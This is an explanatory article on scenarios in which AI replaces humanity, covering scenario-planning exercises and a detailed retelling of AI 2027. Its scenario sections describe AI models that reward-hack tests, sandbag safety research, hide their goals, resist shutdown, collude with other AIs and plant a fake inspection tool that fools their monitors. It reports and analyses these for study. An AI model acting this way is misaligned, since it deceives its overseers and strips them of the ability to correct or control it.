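# Scenarios in which machines replace humanity within a decade or two, and how they are assessed

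## What replacement means and the steps the scenarios share

Replacement means that humanity loses its place to machines. This could happen if people die out, if they survive but permanently lose power, or if they choose to hand the world over to AI systems as their successors. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about manufactured workers who revolt. More recently, some AI researchers have come to think that machines could take humanity's place in the economy, in government or on the planet by the 2030s or 2040s. Others expect the same technology to make people rich and leave them in charge, and still others doubt that either outcome is close.

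### Jobs, power, survival and succession

Job loss alone falls short of replacement, though several scenarios begin with it. A woman who loses her job to a machine keeps her vote, her house and perhaps some shares in the firm that bought the machine. A whole society could similarly live off capital or state payments while AI systems do the work, and still govern itself.

Loss of power, which researchers call disempowerment, goes further. It is a lasting state in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. A country might still hold elections on schedule while AI systems run its ministries, banks and army so completely that no winner could change course. Its citizens might be healthy and well fed. Extinction is worse, and AI systems could cause it without hating people, for example by covering the farmland with data centres.

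A handover differs from all of these because people give up control on purpose. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "we should not be okay" with a handover of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Mowshowitz describes a running dispute over "Handoverism", in which critics accuse Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of planning a handover. He himself thinks there is no plan. Some writers would welcome machine successors, but that is a value judgment, not a forecast. In practice it may be hard to tell a handover from a plain loss of power. For example, every board in an industry might choose to give its firm's management to AI because rivals did, without anyone choosing the result for the industry as a whole.

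### Five more terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. A single system that could both draft a contract and repair a bank's payment software to a professional standard would be a large step toward AGI. The definition in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* covers most cognitive tasks, while the one in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers most tasks, not only cognitive ones. A system that could do all desk work but could not fix a leaking pipe might meet the first definition but not the second, so two forecasters can give different dates for AGI while expecting the same events.

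Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. There is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff lasting under a year would be fast, and one lasting fifteen years would be slow.

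An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a simple example. A company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, a term that people use in two ways. The Indian Express reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which no system has yet done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses it more loosely to mean "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and in that sense it has already begun.

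Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers intended. For example, if a developer who wants working software rewards a model whenever its code passes the tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training methods produce models that cheat for high scores, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano co-invented the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but speaks here for himself.

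### Three doctrines, and one misleading name

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by researchers, executives and commentators and sorts them into three schools.

Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state or company with superintelligence to gain a lead that no one can close, and then to disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. A very small number of humans would stay in control. The losing countries would give up their power to other people who own better machines. The winning country's citizens may not do much better, since whoever controls the system could use it for a coup at home.

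The extinction doctrine is the belief that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or remain permanently disempowered. Amadori and colleagues admit that the label is a little loose, since it also covers futures in which civilisation collapses or people live on in subjection. They keep the name because the doctrine's proponents most often predict extinction.

Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some, most or nearly all of the tasks that people now perform, but the world remains recognisable. Separate states continue to exist, as does an economy in which humans take part "if only as capital holders and consumers". Despite its name, this is the school whose members expect humanity to keep its place, which can confuse readers who also follow the debate about extinction.

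The scheme sorts statements better than it sorts people. Amodei appears under all three headings. He has written that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage, he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and he wrote one of the best-known essays on AI-made prosperity. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are porous. A bigger weakness is that the doctrines group people by the outcome they expect. A sudden machine coup and a slow surrender of control both count as extinction, while Andrew Ng, who thinks AGI is many decades away, shares a heading with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected it within the current US presidential term. Ng and Altman disagree about the next few years, which can be checked, so it helps to look at the steps instead of the outcomes.

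### The chain

Most of the scenarios draw on the same chain of four steps, even when their authors disagree about where it leads.

In these scenarios, the process begins when AI automates AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines. Progress would then be limited by computing power and energy rather than by the supply of human experts. Amadori and colleagues note that AI might loosen even those limits by helping to design and produce faster chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a milestone for this step, the "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, a company has reached it when it would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Stan (2026), in *The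 window for action may close*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that such automation could set off an intelligence explosion.

Capable systems then spread through firms and states. Competition is enough to drive this, without any conspiracy. Bengio told the US Senate that organisations may come to rely on AI for decisions as it becomes faster and cheaper than people. Armies face the same pressure more severely, because a general who insists on human judgement may lose to one who does not. Each act of delegation can be sensible on its own, but each makes the systems harder to shut down, since people are reluctant to switch off a system that runs the power grid.

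In the next step, robots and automated factories, mines and power stations become able to keep themselves going. AI systems run on chips and electricity, and people currently make and maintain both. As long as that holds, machines that got rid of people would soon stop working. Much of the existing machinery may not need replacing. David Dalrymple, a researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, points out that reprogrammable devices already control much of the world's infrastructure.

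Finally, firms and states stop needing people, or people lose the ability to object. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain the loss of economic leverage by analogy with the "resource curse", the hypothesis that rulers whose income comes from oil have little reason to educate their people or give them freedoms. A state whose income comes from AI labour could be in the same position. The ability to object depends on other things, such as whether soldiers can refuse an order or whether anyone can still turn the machines off. People could stop being needed economically and still be able to object, as pensioners can.

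### Where the four main views part

People who expect a rapid takeover rely almost entirely on the automation of AI research. If it produces superintelligence within months, a takeover would not depend on firms and ministries adopting the system first. Christiano lists hacking, political persuasion, drones and new weapons among the advantages that AI systems could have over humanity, and he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Proponents of this view do not rely on the second step in the chain, wide adoption, although it would make a takeover easier. The machines could build up their physical economy after the takeover.

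Scenarios of gradual replacement diverge earlier, because they don't require an intelligence explosion. In these scenarios, the harm comes from AI spreading through firms and states. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, fear that the economy, culture and government could each gradually move beyond human influence until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any AI system pursuing it as a goal. The remaining steps still follow, but more slowly.

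Scenarios of abundance under human control include much of the chain but not its last step. Amodei has described a world in which, over five to ten years, AI helps defeat most diseases and lifts billions of people out of poverty. Altman expects the price of labour to fall toward zero and would tax capital and give citizens a share in its ownership. People would stop being useful as workers but keep their say as voters and owners. This outcome assumes that the AI systems do what their operators want and that the operators share the proceeds when nothing forces them to. The danger that Drago and Laine describe concerns the second assumption, and it would remain even if engineers solved misalignment completely.

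Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Gary Marcus, all prominent AI researchers or critics, deny that the field's current approach is on a path to AGI, so they reject the first step of the replacement scenarios. Their remarks in the survey by Amadori and colleagues predate the results of 2026. Naam makes a more current case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He grants that AI is impressive but argues, from data on work inside OpenAI and Google, that it does far less on messy real tasks than one would expect from its test scores. His objection applies to both automated research and adoption. He acknowledges a gap in his evidence, because Anthropic, the source of the strongest evidence of acceleration, has released much less data of this kind.

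### Where AI stands in late 2026

Frontier models now surpass people at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Common Dreams called the claim unverified, while Mowshowitz later treated it as settled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved forecasters most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence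 that METR found most informative, and OpenAI's own data, published the same month, showed only a small increase on a similar measure. Human researchers still direct the work, and METR does not think that AI can yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them. Even so, Lifland and colleagues, several of whom wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates to superintelligence within a year, but calls the extrapolation naive.

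### Why a decade or two matters

Someone can accept every step and still think that replacement will take a century. The dispute over dates matters because the dates determine how long people have to prepare.

In 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability, the branch of safety research that studies what goes on inside a model, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. He wrote in the same essay that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, the method would arrive years after the AI it is meant to inspect. If such AI came in 2045 instead, the method would be ready at least a decade before it. An intelligence explosion would make inspection harder because, as Rodriguez notes, each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next.

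Institutions are slow too. In 2023 many experts and business leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments, but none followed. Requirements for independent audits of AI companies are only now taking shape in the United States, according to Mother Jones. The hopeful view of employment also assumes there will be time for workers to retrain and for new industries to grow and hire them, as happened after earlier waves of automation. Workers might manage this over twenty years, but it is much harder to see how they would in three.

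Machines would also face delays, because chip plants, power stations and robot factories take years to build. That may be part of why Dalrymple gives two dates. He puts human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, neither of which requires robots. If he is right about the order, people would have to act before the earlier date to prevent extinction, and they could miss it while daily life still looked much as it does now.

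## How scenario planning is applied to advanced AI

Governments have to prepare for AI before forecasters agree on the dates, and scenario planning is one way to do it. Planners write several quite different accounts of what could happen and ask how their organisation would fare in each, rather than planning only for the most likely future. Paul Schoemaker's *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995) recommended the method to managers as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision. One of its examples is Newton Baker, a US secretary of war who thought the idea of aircraft sinking battleships so silly that he offered to stand on the bridge while someone tried.

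### What Shell learned

Scenario planning became famous through the oil company Shell, where the economist Pierre Wack ran the group that studied the business environment from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. They assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so people learn to trust them, but the forecasts then fail at turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

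Shell's early scenarios weren't much better. In France, the planners combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would open up the oil market, to get four futures. A worldwide set followed, which varied economic growth, oil taxes and competition from coal and nuclear power. Top managers found nothing in it they could act on. Wack calls these "first-generation" scenarios and complains that they only put numbers on what everyone already knew to be uncertain, such as whether oil would cost $20 or $40 a barrel.

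The planners then looked for what he calls predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, will cause flooding downstream within days. To find such elements in the oil market, the planners sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by how much extra income each could usefully spend. No country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had large reserves but little use for more income, and Indonesia needed the income but didn't have enough oil. The countries that could have met the growing demand therefore had no good reason to, so a supply crisis was coming whatever else happened. Only its date, its size and people's reactions to it were uncertain.

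In September 1972 the planners showed managers two families of scenarios. In the first, a disruption arrived in 1975, and either markets dealt with it, governments did, or nobody did. In the second, there was enough oil, and the planners used these scenarios to show executives what would have to happen for their own expectations to come true. The "three miracles" scenario required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to deplete their fields for the buyers' benefit, and no wars or accidents, because there would be no spare capacity to replace lost supply. The oil embargo began about a year after the presentation, in the autumn of 1973.

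Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios, though people often tell this story as a triumph of foresight. He concluded that a good document does little good unless it changes how managers see the world. Forty years later, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) still argue in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that companies must link scenarios to their other processes to get the full benefit. Wack was also describing his own department, so his account of how well it prepared Shell is not independent.

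### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these three needs to predictive, explorative and normative thinking.

A predictive scenario describes what its writer expects to happen. Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", written in 2021, follows one detailed timeline of AI progress, and the better-known *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, is closer to this type than to the others. Shell's scenarios were exploratory, as are most government ones. In a normative exercise, people describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there, which planners call backcasting. Much confusion about AI scenarios comes from mixing up these types. A reader who mistakes an exploratory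 story about a machine takeover for a forecast may think its authors far more pessimistic than they are.

### The UK government's five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the most thorough official example of scenario planning for advanced AI. It updates a set of scenarios that the Office developed with over 70 experts in 2023 and published in 2025.

The Office used morphological analysis to produce the original set. In this method, planners list the factors that matter, give each a few possible values, write out every combination, and remove any that contain two values that cannot go together. The Office began with five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly and that nobody can predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations, and a single impossible pair would remove eight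 of them. The checks left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

For the June 2026 update, the Office made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI and how many jobs it destroys are separate matters. It also replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5. Whether a high score is good depends on the uncertainty. On security, 5 means that AI systems mostly do as intended and stay under control, but on displacement it means that they mainly replace workers instead of helping them. Scores are relative to what is plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 describes AI well ahead of mid-2026 systems.

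| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good data and better designs. AI writes nearly all code but remains poor at open-ended work, and the job losses fall mostly on junior staff. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones, which helps both businesses and criminals. Operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether, and some of these rogue systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown, even though this is one of the Office's two scenarios with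 the least capable AI.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share the same level of capability, with AI able to do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate the work instead, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Managers still approve the big strategic decisions but overrule the AI less and less. Because AI is equally capable in both scenarios, the difference between them has to come from how people use it, who owns it and whether countries cooperate.

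### Take-Off

Take-Off is the scenario that comes closest to machines replacing humanity. Automated AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They learn continuously, almost never make mistakes and coordinate with each other too fast for people to follow. Decades' worth of scientific progress happens in a few years.

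In one scenario, the leading American AI companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which controls the best systems and gives close allies access months later. China has nationalised its AI sector and is not far behind. Each side fears that a small lead would let the other blind and disarm it through cyberattacks, so both develop AI hastily and carelessly.

Meanwhile, the leading system has picked up goals during training that its developers never intended, including resisting human control, and it hides them well. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks like an isolated fault, each repair seems to work, and nobody can read its reasoning any more. Officials dismiss the worries because of the race. By 2030 the AI controls critical systems and is covertly sabotaging work that could limit its freedom.

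The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. People who own assets do very well. Humans still sign off on major decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives the system still more room to pursue its own aims.

The Office looks ahead to 2040 more briefly and with less confidence. Growth could become unprecedented, with the gains going to whoever owns the computing power, energy and capital. Robots would take over physical work more slowly than AI took over office work, but doing so on a large scale by 2040 looks increasingly likely. Conflict over chip supplies could break out. Finally, humans could lose control of AI systems, which "could resort to extreme measures to maintain or gain further power", such as cyberattacks, dangerous science, disrupting infrastructure or persuading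 powerful people. In the most extreme case, this could threaten humanity's existence. The Office adds that even if the systems had no hostile aims, people with bad intentions could use them to do critical harm.

The Take-Off scenario stops just short of a takeover. AI research is automated and AI spreads through firms and states, but the machines of 2030 still depend on people for much physical work. The Office describes what the system could do next but doesn't predict that it will.

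In the outlook for Transformation Economy, the Office also writes that even if the systems remain secure, humans "will likely become increasingly disempowered" as they delegate more key decisions. This would be a gradual replacement that involves no hidden goals. The Office calls it likely, whereas it said only that the violent outcome could happen.

### What the UK set leaves out

The Office gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any response by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. This makes the bad futures look worse than they might be, since the government could act to improve them. The stories end in 2030, and each scenario has only a few paragraphs on the 2030s, the decade that matters most for assessing replacement by the 2040s.

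The Office acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be used more, although law, habit or cost might prevent this. It does not discuss a second gap. Its only scenario with top capability also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so a department can't use the set to explore what would happen if superintelligence arrived and faithfully obeyed its owners. This omission is serious because the problem raised by Drago and Laine, of rulers who no longer need their people, would appear most clearly in that case.

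Scenarios also become outdated. In the two middle futures, AI far outperforms experts in mathematics by 2030, but Mother Jones reported in 2026 that frontier models already surpass people in the subject. This doesn't mean either future is unfolding, because both also require AI to do most remote jobs, and Naam's data on messy real work are a reason to doubt that it will.

### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

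The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method to build its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It listed 25 factors and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. It excluded job loss, for example, because that depends largely on how autonomous the AI is. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, and a safety treaty counts only if at least 20 countries or regions join, including the US, the EU and China.

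Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The team removed 128 of them by ruling out an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it judged that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without that automation. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, which 20 experts from outside the AI industry helped to revise.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* simplifies the possibilities to two questions: whether automated research makes AI improve fast or progress comes gradually, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The five resulting scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

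In the Plateau scenario, AI companies run out of good data and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but people keep cheap and useful tools ("A bright winter"). If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model openly, a research collective strips out its safeguards within months, and automated hacking overwhelms shops and town halls ("Decentralised mayhem"). The Big AI scenario leads either to an economy run by tireless digital workers or to a handful of firms that even governments cannot challenge. In other scenarios, a major AI incident leads to diplomacy, and an arms race ends in either a long standoff or a war. In the ending "Loss of Control", AI systems trying to consolidate their power drive a surge in computing during 2031 and 2032.

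Plateau is already out of date. It describes progress levelling off further by late 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026. Progress could still stall later.

Both sets include a mild slowdown, a future in which open models contribute to a crime wave, and a runaway takeoff. This similarity is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the Centre for Future Generations used much the same technique and at least two experts, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both projects. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* also advised the Centre.

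The Centre says it left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. That is reasonable for an exercise meant to find weaknesses, but it means the number of grim scenarios doesn't show how likely a grim future is.

### Acting a scenario out

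In a tabletop exercise, participants have to make decisions within a scenario instead of just reading it. They play ministers, generals or heads of AI companies. A facilitator tells them what has just happened, and they choose a response under time pressure. The facilitator then works out the consequences and the next round begins. RAND, an American research institute, and the Intelligence Rising project both run such exercises about AI.

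Role-playing exercises are useful because players may do things that no author would have written. A player acting as a minister might refuse to shut down a system that everyone at the table agrees is dangerous, because hospitals now depend on it. The weakness is that the facilitator decides which actions succeed. If the rules say that a rival always catches up within a year, the players will probably race, and that result reflects the rules at least as much as how governments behave. A single session also shows only one possible course of events, and other players might have produced a different one.

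### Tests for a good scenario

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual criteria for scenarios. A scenario should be plausible, meaning only that it can happen, and its parts should be consistent with each other. It should bear on a decision the reader faces and challenge what the reader expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, not just in degree.

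Take-Off does well on most of these criteria. It is challenging for a civil servant used to gradual change, and its parts fit together, since the race explains why officials ignore the warnings. Its plausibility depends on whether automated research can produce such a leap by 2029, a disputed empirical question that a scenario cannot settle.

Wack's standard is harder to meet, because he wanted scenarios to explain why the actors would behave as they do. His three-miracles exercise would suit AI well. Augmented Growth, the most comfortable of the British futures, depends on safety research succeeding, allies agreeing on common standards, and scarce computing power slowing automation long enough for workers to adapt. None of these is absurd, but listing them shows readers who assumed things would work out what has to go right. The Office itself warns that AI may not keep complementing workers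 in the long run.

It is uncertain whether scenario planning cures tunnel vision. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, and note that a workshop usually produces only three to five stories and reflects the biases of the experts who run it. Schoemaker found that asking people to give reasons for extreme outcomes can backfire, because they find the reasons implausible and become more confident in a narrow range.

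As an alternative to workshops, Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that generates scenarios from a set of rules about who can do what to whom. In one trial they gave it the relations among six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It produced eight outcomes, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars did break out among those countries over the next five years, and each was the ending of one of the scenarios. The match is less impressive because the researchers designed the program after the wars had begun. The trial still illustrates what to expect from the method. The scenarios included the wars that happened but also some that did not, and the program does not rank scenarios by likelihood.

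### What a set of scenarios can and cannot settle

Scenario planning is mainly used to test whether a policy would work in several possible futures, without having to predict which one will happen. Suppose a government requires a human to approve every important decision that an AI system makes. This works well enough in Slow Burn, where the systems still need people to step in from time to time, and in Augmented Growth, where it fits how people already work. In Transformation Economy, managers still approve decisions but rarely disagree with the system. In Take-Off, the person approving cannot follow the system's reasoning, and the system is hiding its aims. The rule therefore provides little real oversight in the two scenarios where it matters most. A government that saw this in advance might also fund independent checks on the AI, or keep some decisions away from it altogether.

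A set of scenarios does not show which future is likely. The planners chose the five scenarios for variety, so it would be wrong to give each a 20 percent chance. A detailed story can also easily feel more probable than it is. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. That may be right, and ministers do not need probabilities to adopt a cheap policy that helps in every scenario. But it is hard to see how they could decide whether to pay for an expensive policy that helps only in Take-Off without some view of how likely that scenario is.

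In practice, users decide for themselves which scenarios to plan for. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It explained that the strategic question for health and social care is how the country uses advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. Leaving out both slowdown scenarios implies that the department thought them unlikely, or at least chose not to prepare for them. Wack did much the same at Shell. In 1972 he judged a supply disruption the most likely outcome, and a year later his team dropped the scenarios in which there would be enough oil.

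## Rapid takeover by a superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the one course of events they found most plausible, which the British planners did not attempt. The scenario ends with machines killing nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, his co-author Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story. They admit that much of it is guesswork, but they think it "strikingly plausible that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade", and they believe society is nowhere near ready.

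Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a similar outcome in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published five months later, but their argument hardly depends on when superintelligence arrives. They argue that training does not give an AI the goals its developers intended, so a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would very probably kill us.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

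The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up its own development in the story, and the authors say their guesses become much less certain. They allow one year for AI to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task, but think it could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

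The team added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 because its title had caused confusion. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median, the date with even odds on either side, was later. This is because AGI could easily come ten years after 2027 but could not have come ten years before it. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, according to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

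The method also biases the scenario towards speed. Over any two or three years something unlikely usually happens, such as a war or a stock market crash, and most such events would delay a huge engineering project. No single event is likely enough to be the most plausible next step, so a writer who always chooses that step leaves them all out.

Some readers suspected that a story like this might help bring about what it describes. Kokotajlo and Lifland deny having that aim in their footnotes and say they hope none of it happens.

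### From coding agents to Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In late 2025 it trains Agent-1, which is good at many things but especially at AI research. OpenBrain focuses on this skill because automating its own research can extend its lead.

AI 2027 uses a multiplier to express how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

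| Date | System | Multiplier | Situation at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI codes quickly but fails at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 200,000 copies outdo the best human programmers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most human researchers have nothing useful to add |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | The Chinese project's multiplier is 10 |
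| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any person |

These figures are lower than the size of the workforce might suggest. Agent-3's copies amount to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but they only quadruple the pace, because the company still has to wait for experiments to run.

China, meanwhile, has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI. In mid-2026 it starts to merge its companies' research around a fictional leading company, DeepCent. In February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. They use an insider's credentials to copy the model from about 25 servers, taking roughly 4 percent from each, in under two hours. The US responds with cyberattacks that do little damage. DeepCent still has only half of OpenBrain's computing power and never catches up, but it stays close enough that American officials are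 afraid to pause.

Earlier models in the scenario work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in words, which researchers can read. Agent-3 instead passes long strings of numbers back to itself. These can hold over a thousand times more information than a word, but people cannot easily interpret them. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". As far as its authors knew, no leading company was using it in its best models in early 2025, probably because it makes training less efficient. They forecast that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027.

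OpenBrain's safety team trains Agent-3 to be honest and catches it in fewer lies over time. But the team can't tell whether the model has become more honest or just better at lying. Training rewards claims that look true, whether or not they are, except in areas like mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

Agent-4 goes further, in that it understands that its goals differ from the company's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. Roughly, it wants to continue doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, since it happens to them all the time, but the collective protects itself much as a human organisation would. Agent-4 keeps doing good work rather than trying to escape, so that OpenBrain will let it design the next model, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

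The humans notice warning signs. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if they had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes, which are detectors trained to spot bad intentions in a model's internal activity, keep going off because copies are thinking about deception and takeover. But the probes are known for false alarms, and each oddity could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but a rival company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

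### The vote and the takeover

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee the project. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. (In the scenario's other ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people stay in charge.) OpenBrain makes some quick changes and the warning signs disappear, but the problem is real and the changes don't fix it.

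Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is extremely good at office politics. It knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake inspection tool that passes every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. China's leader, frightened by his scientists' warnings, offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The President refuses because America is winning. *AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

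In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but governments advised by Agent-5 are so generous that few object. The Chinese AI works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it at humanity's expense. Each AI then persuades its country's generals that the other side is building terrible weapons. In response, both countries set aside special zones where AI plans the factories and tells human workers how to build them. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with people makes it grow faster.

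A treaty ends the arms race in 2029. The two countries replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help everyone flourish but really serves the AIs that designed it. Most diseases are curable and poverty is over, so people trust it more each week. By 2030, the only land left for new factories is land where people live. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that quietly infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

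### Yudkowsky and Soares on training

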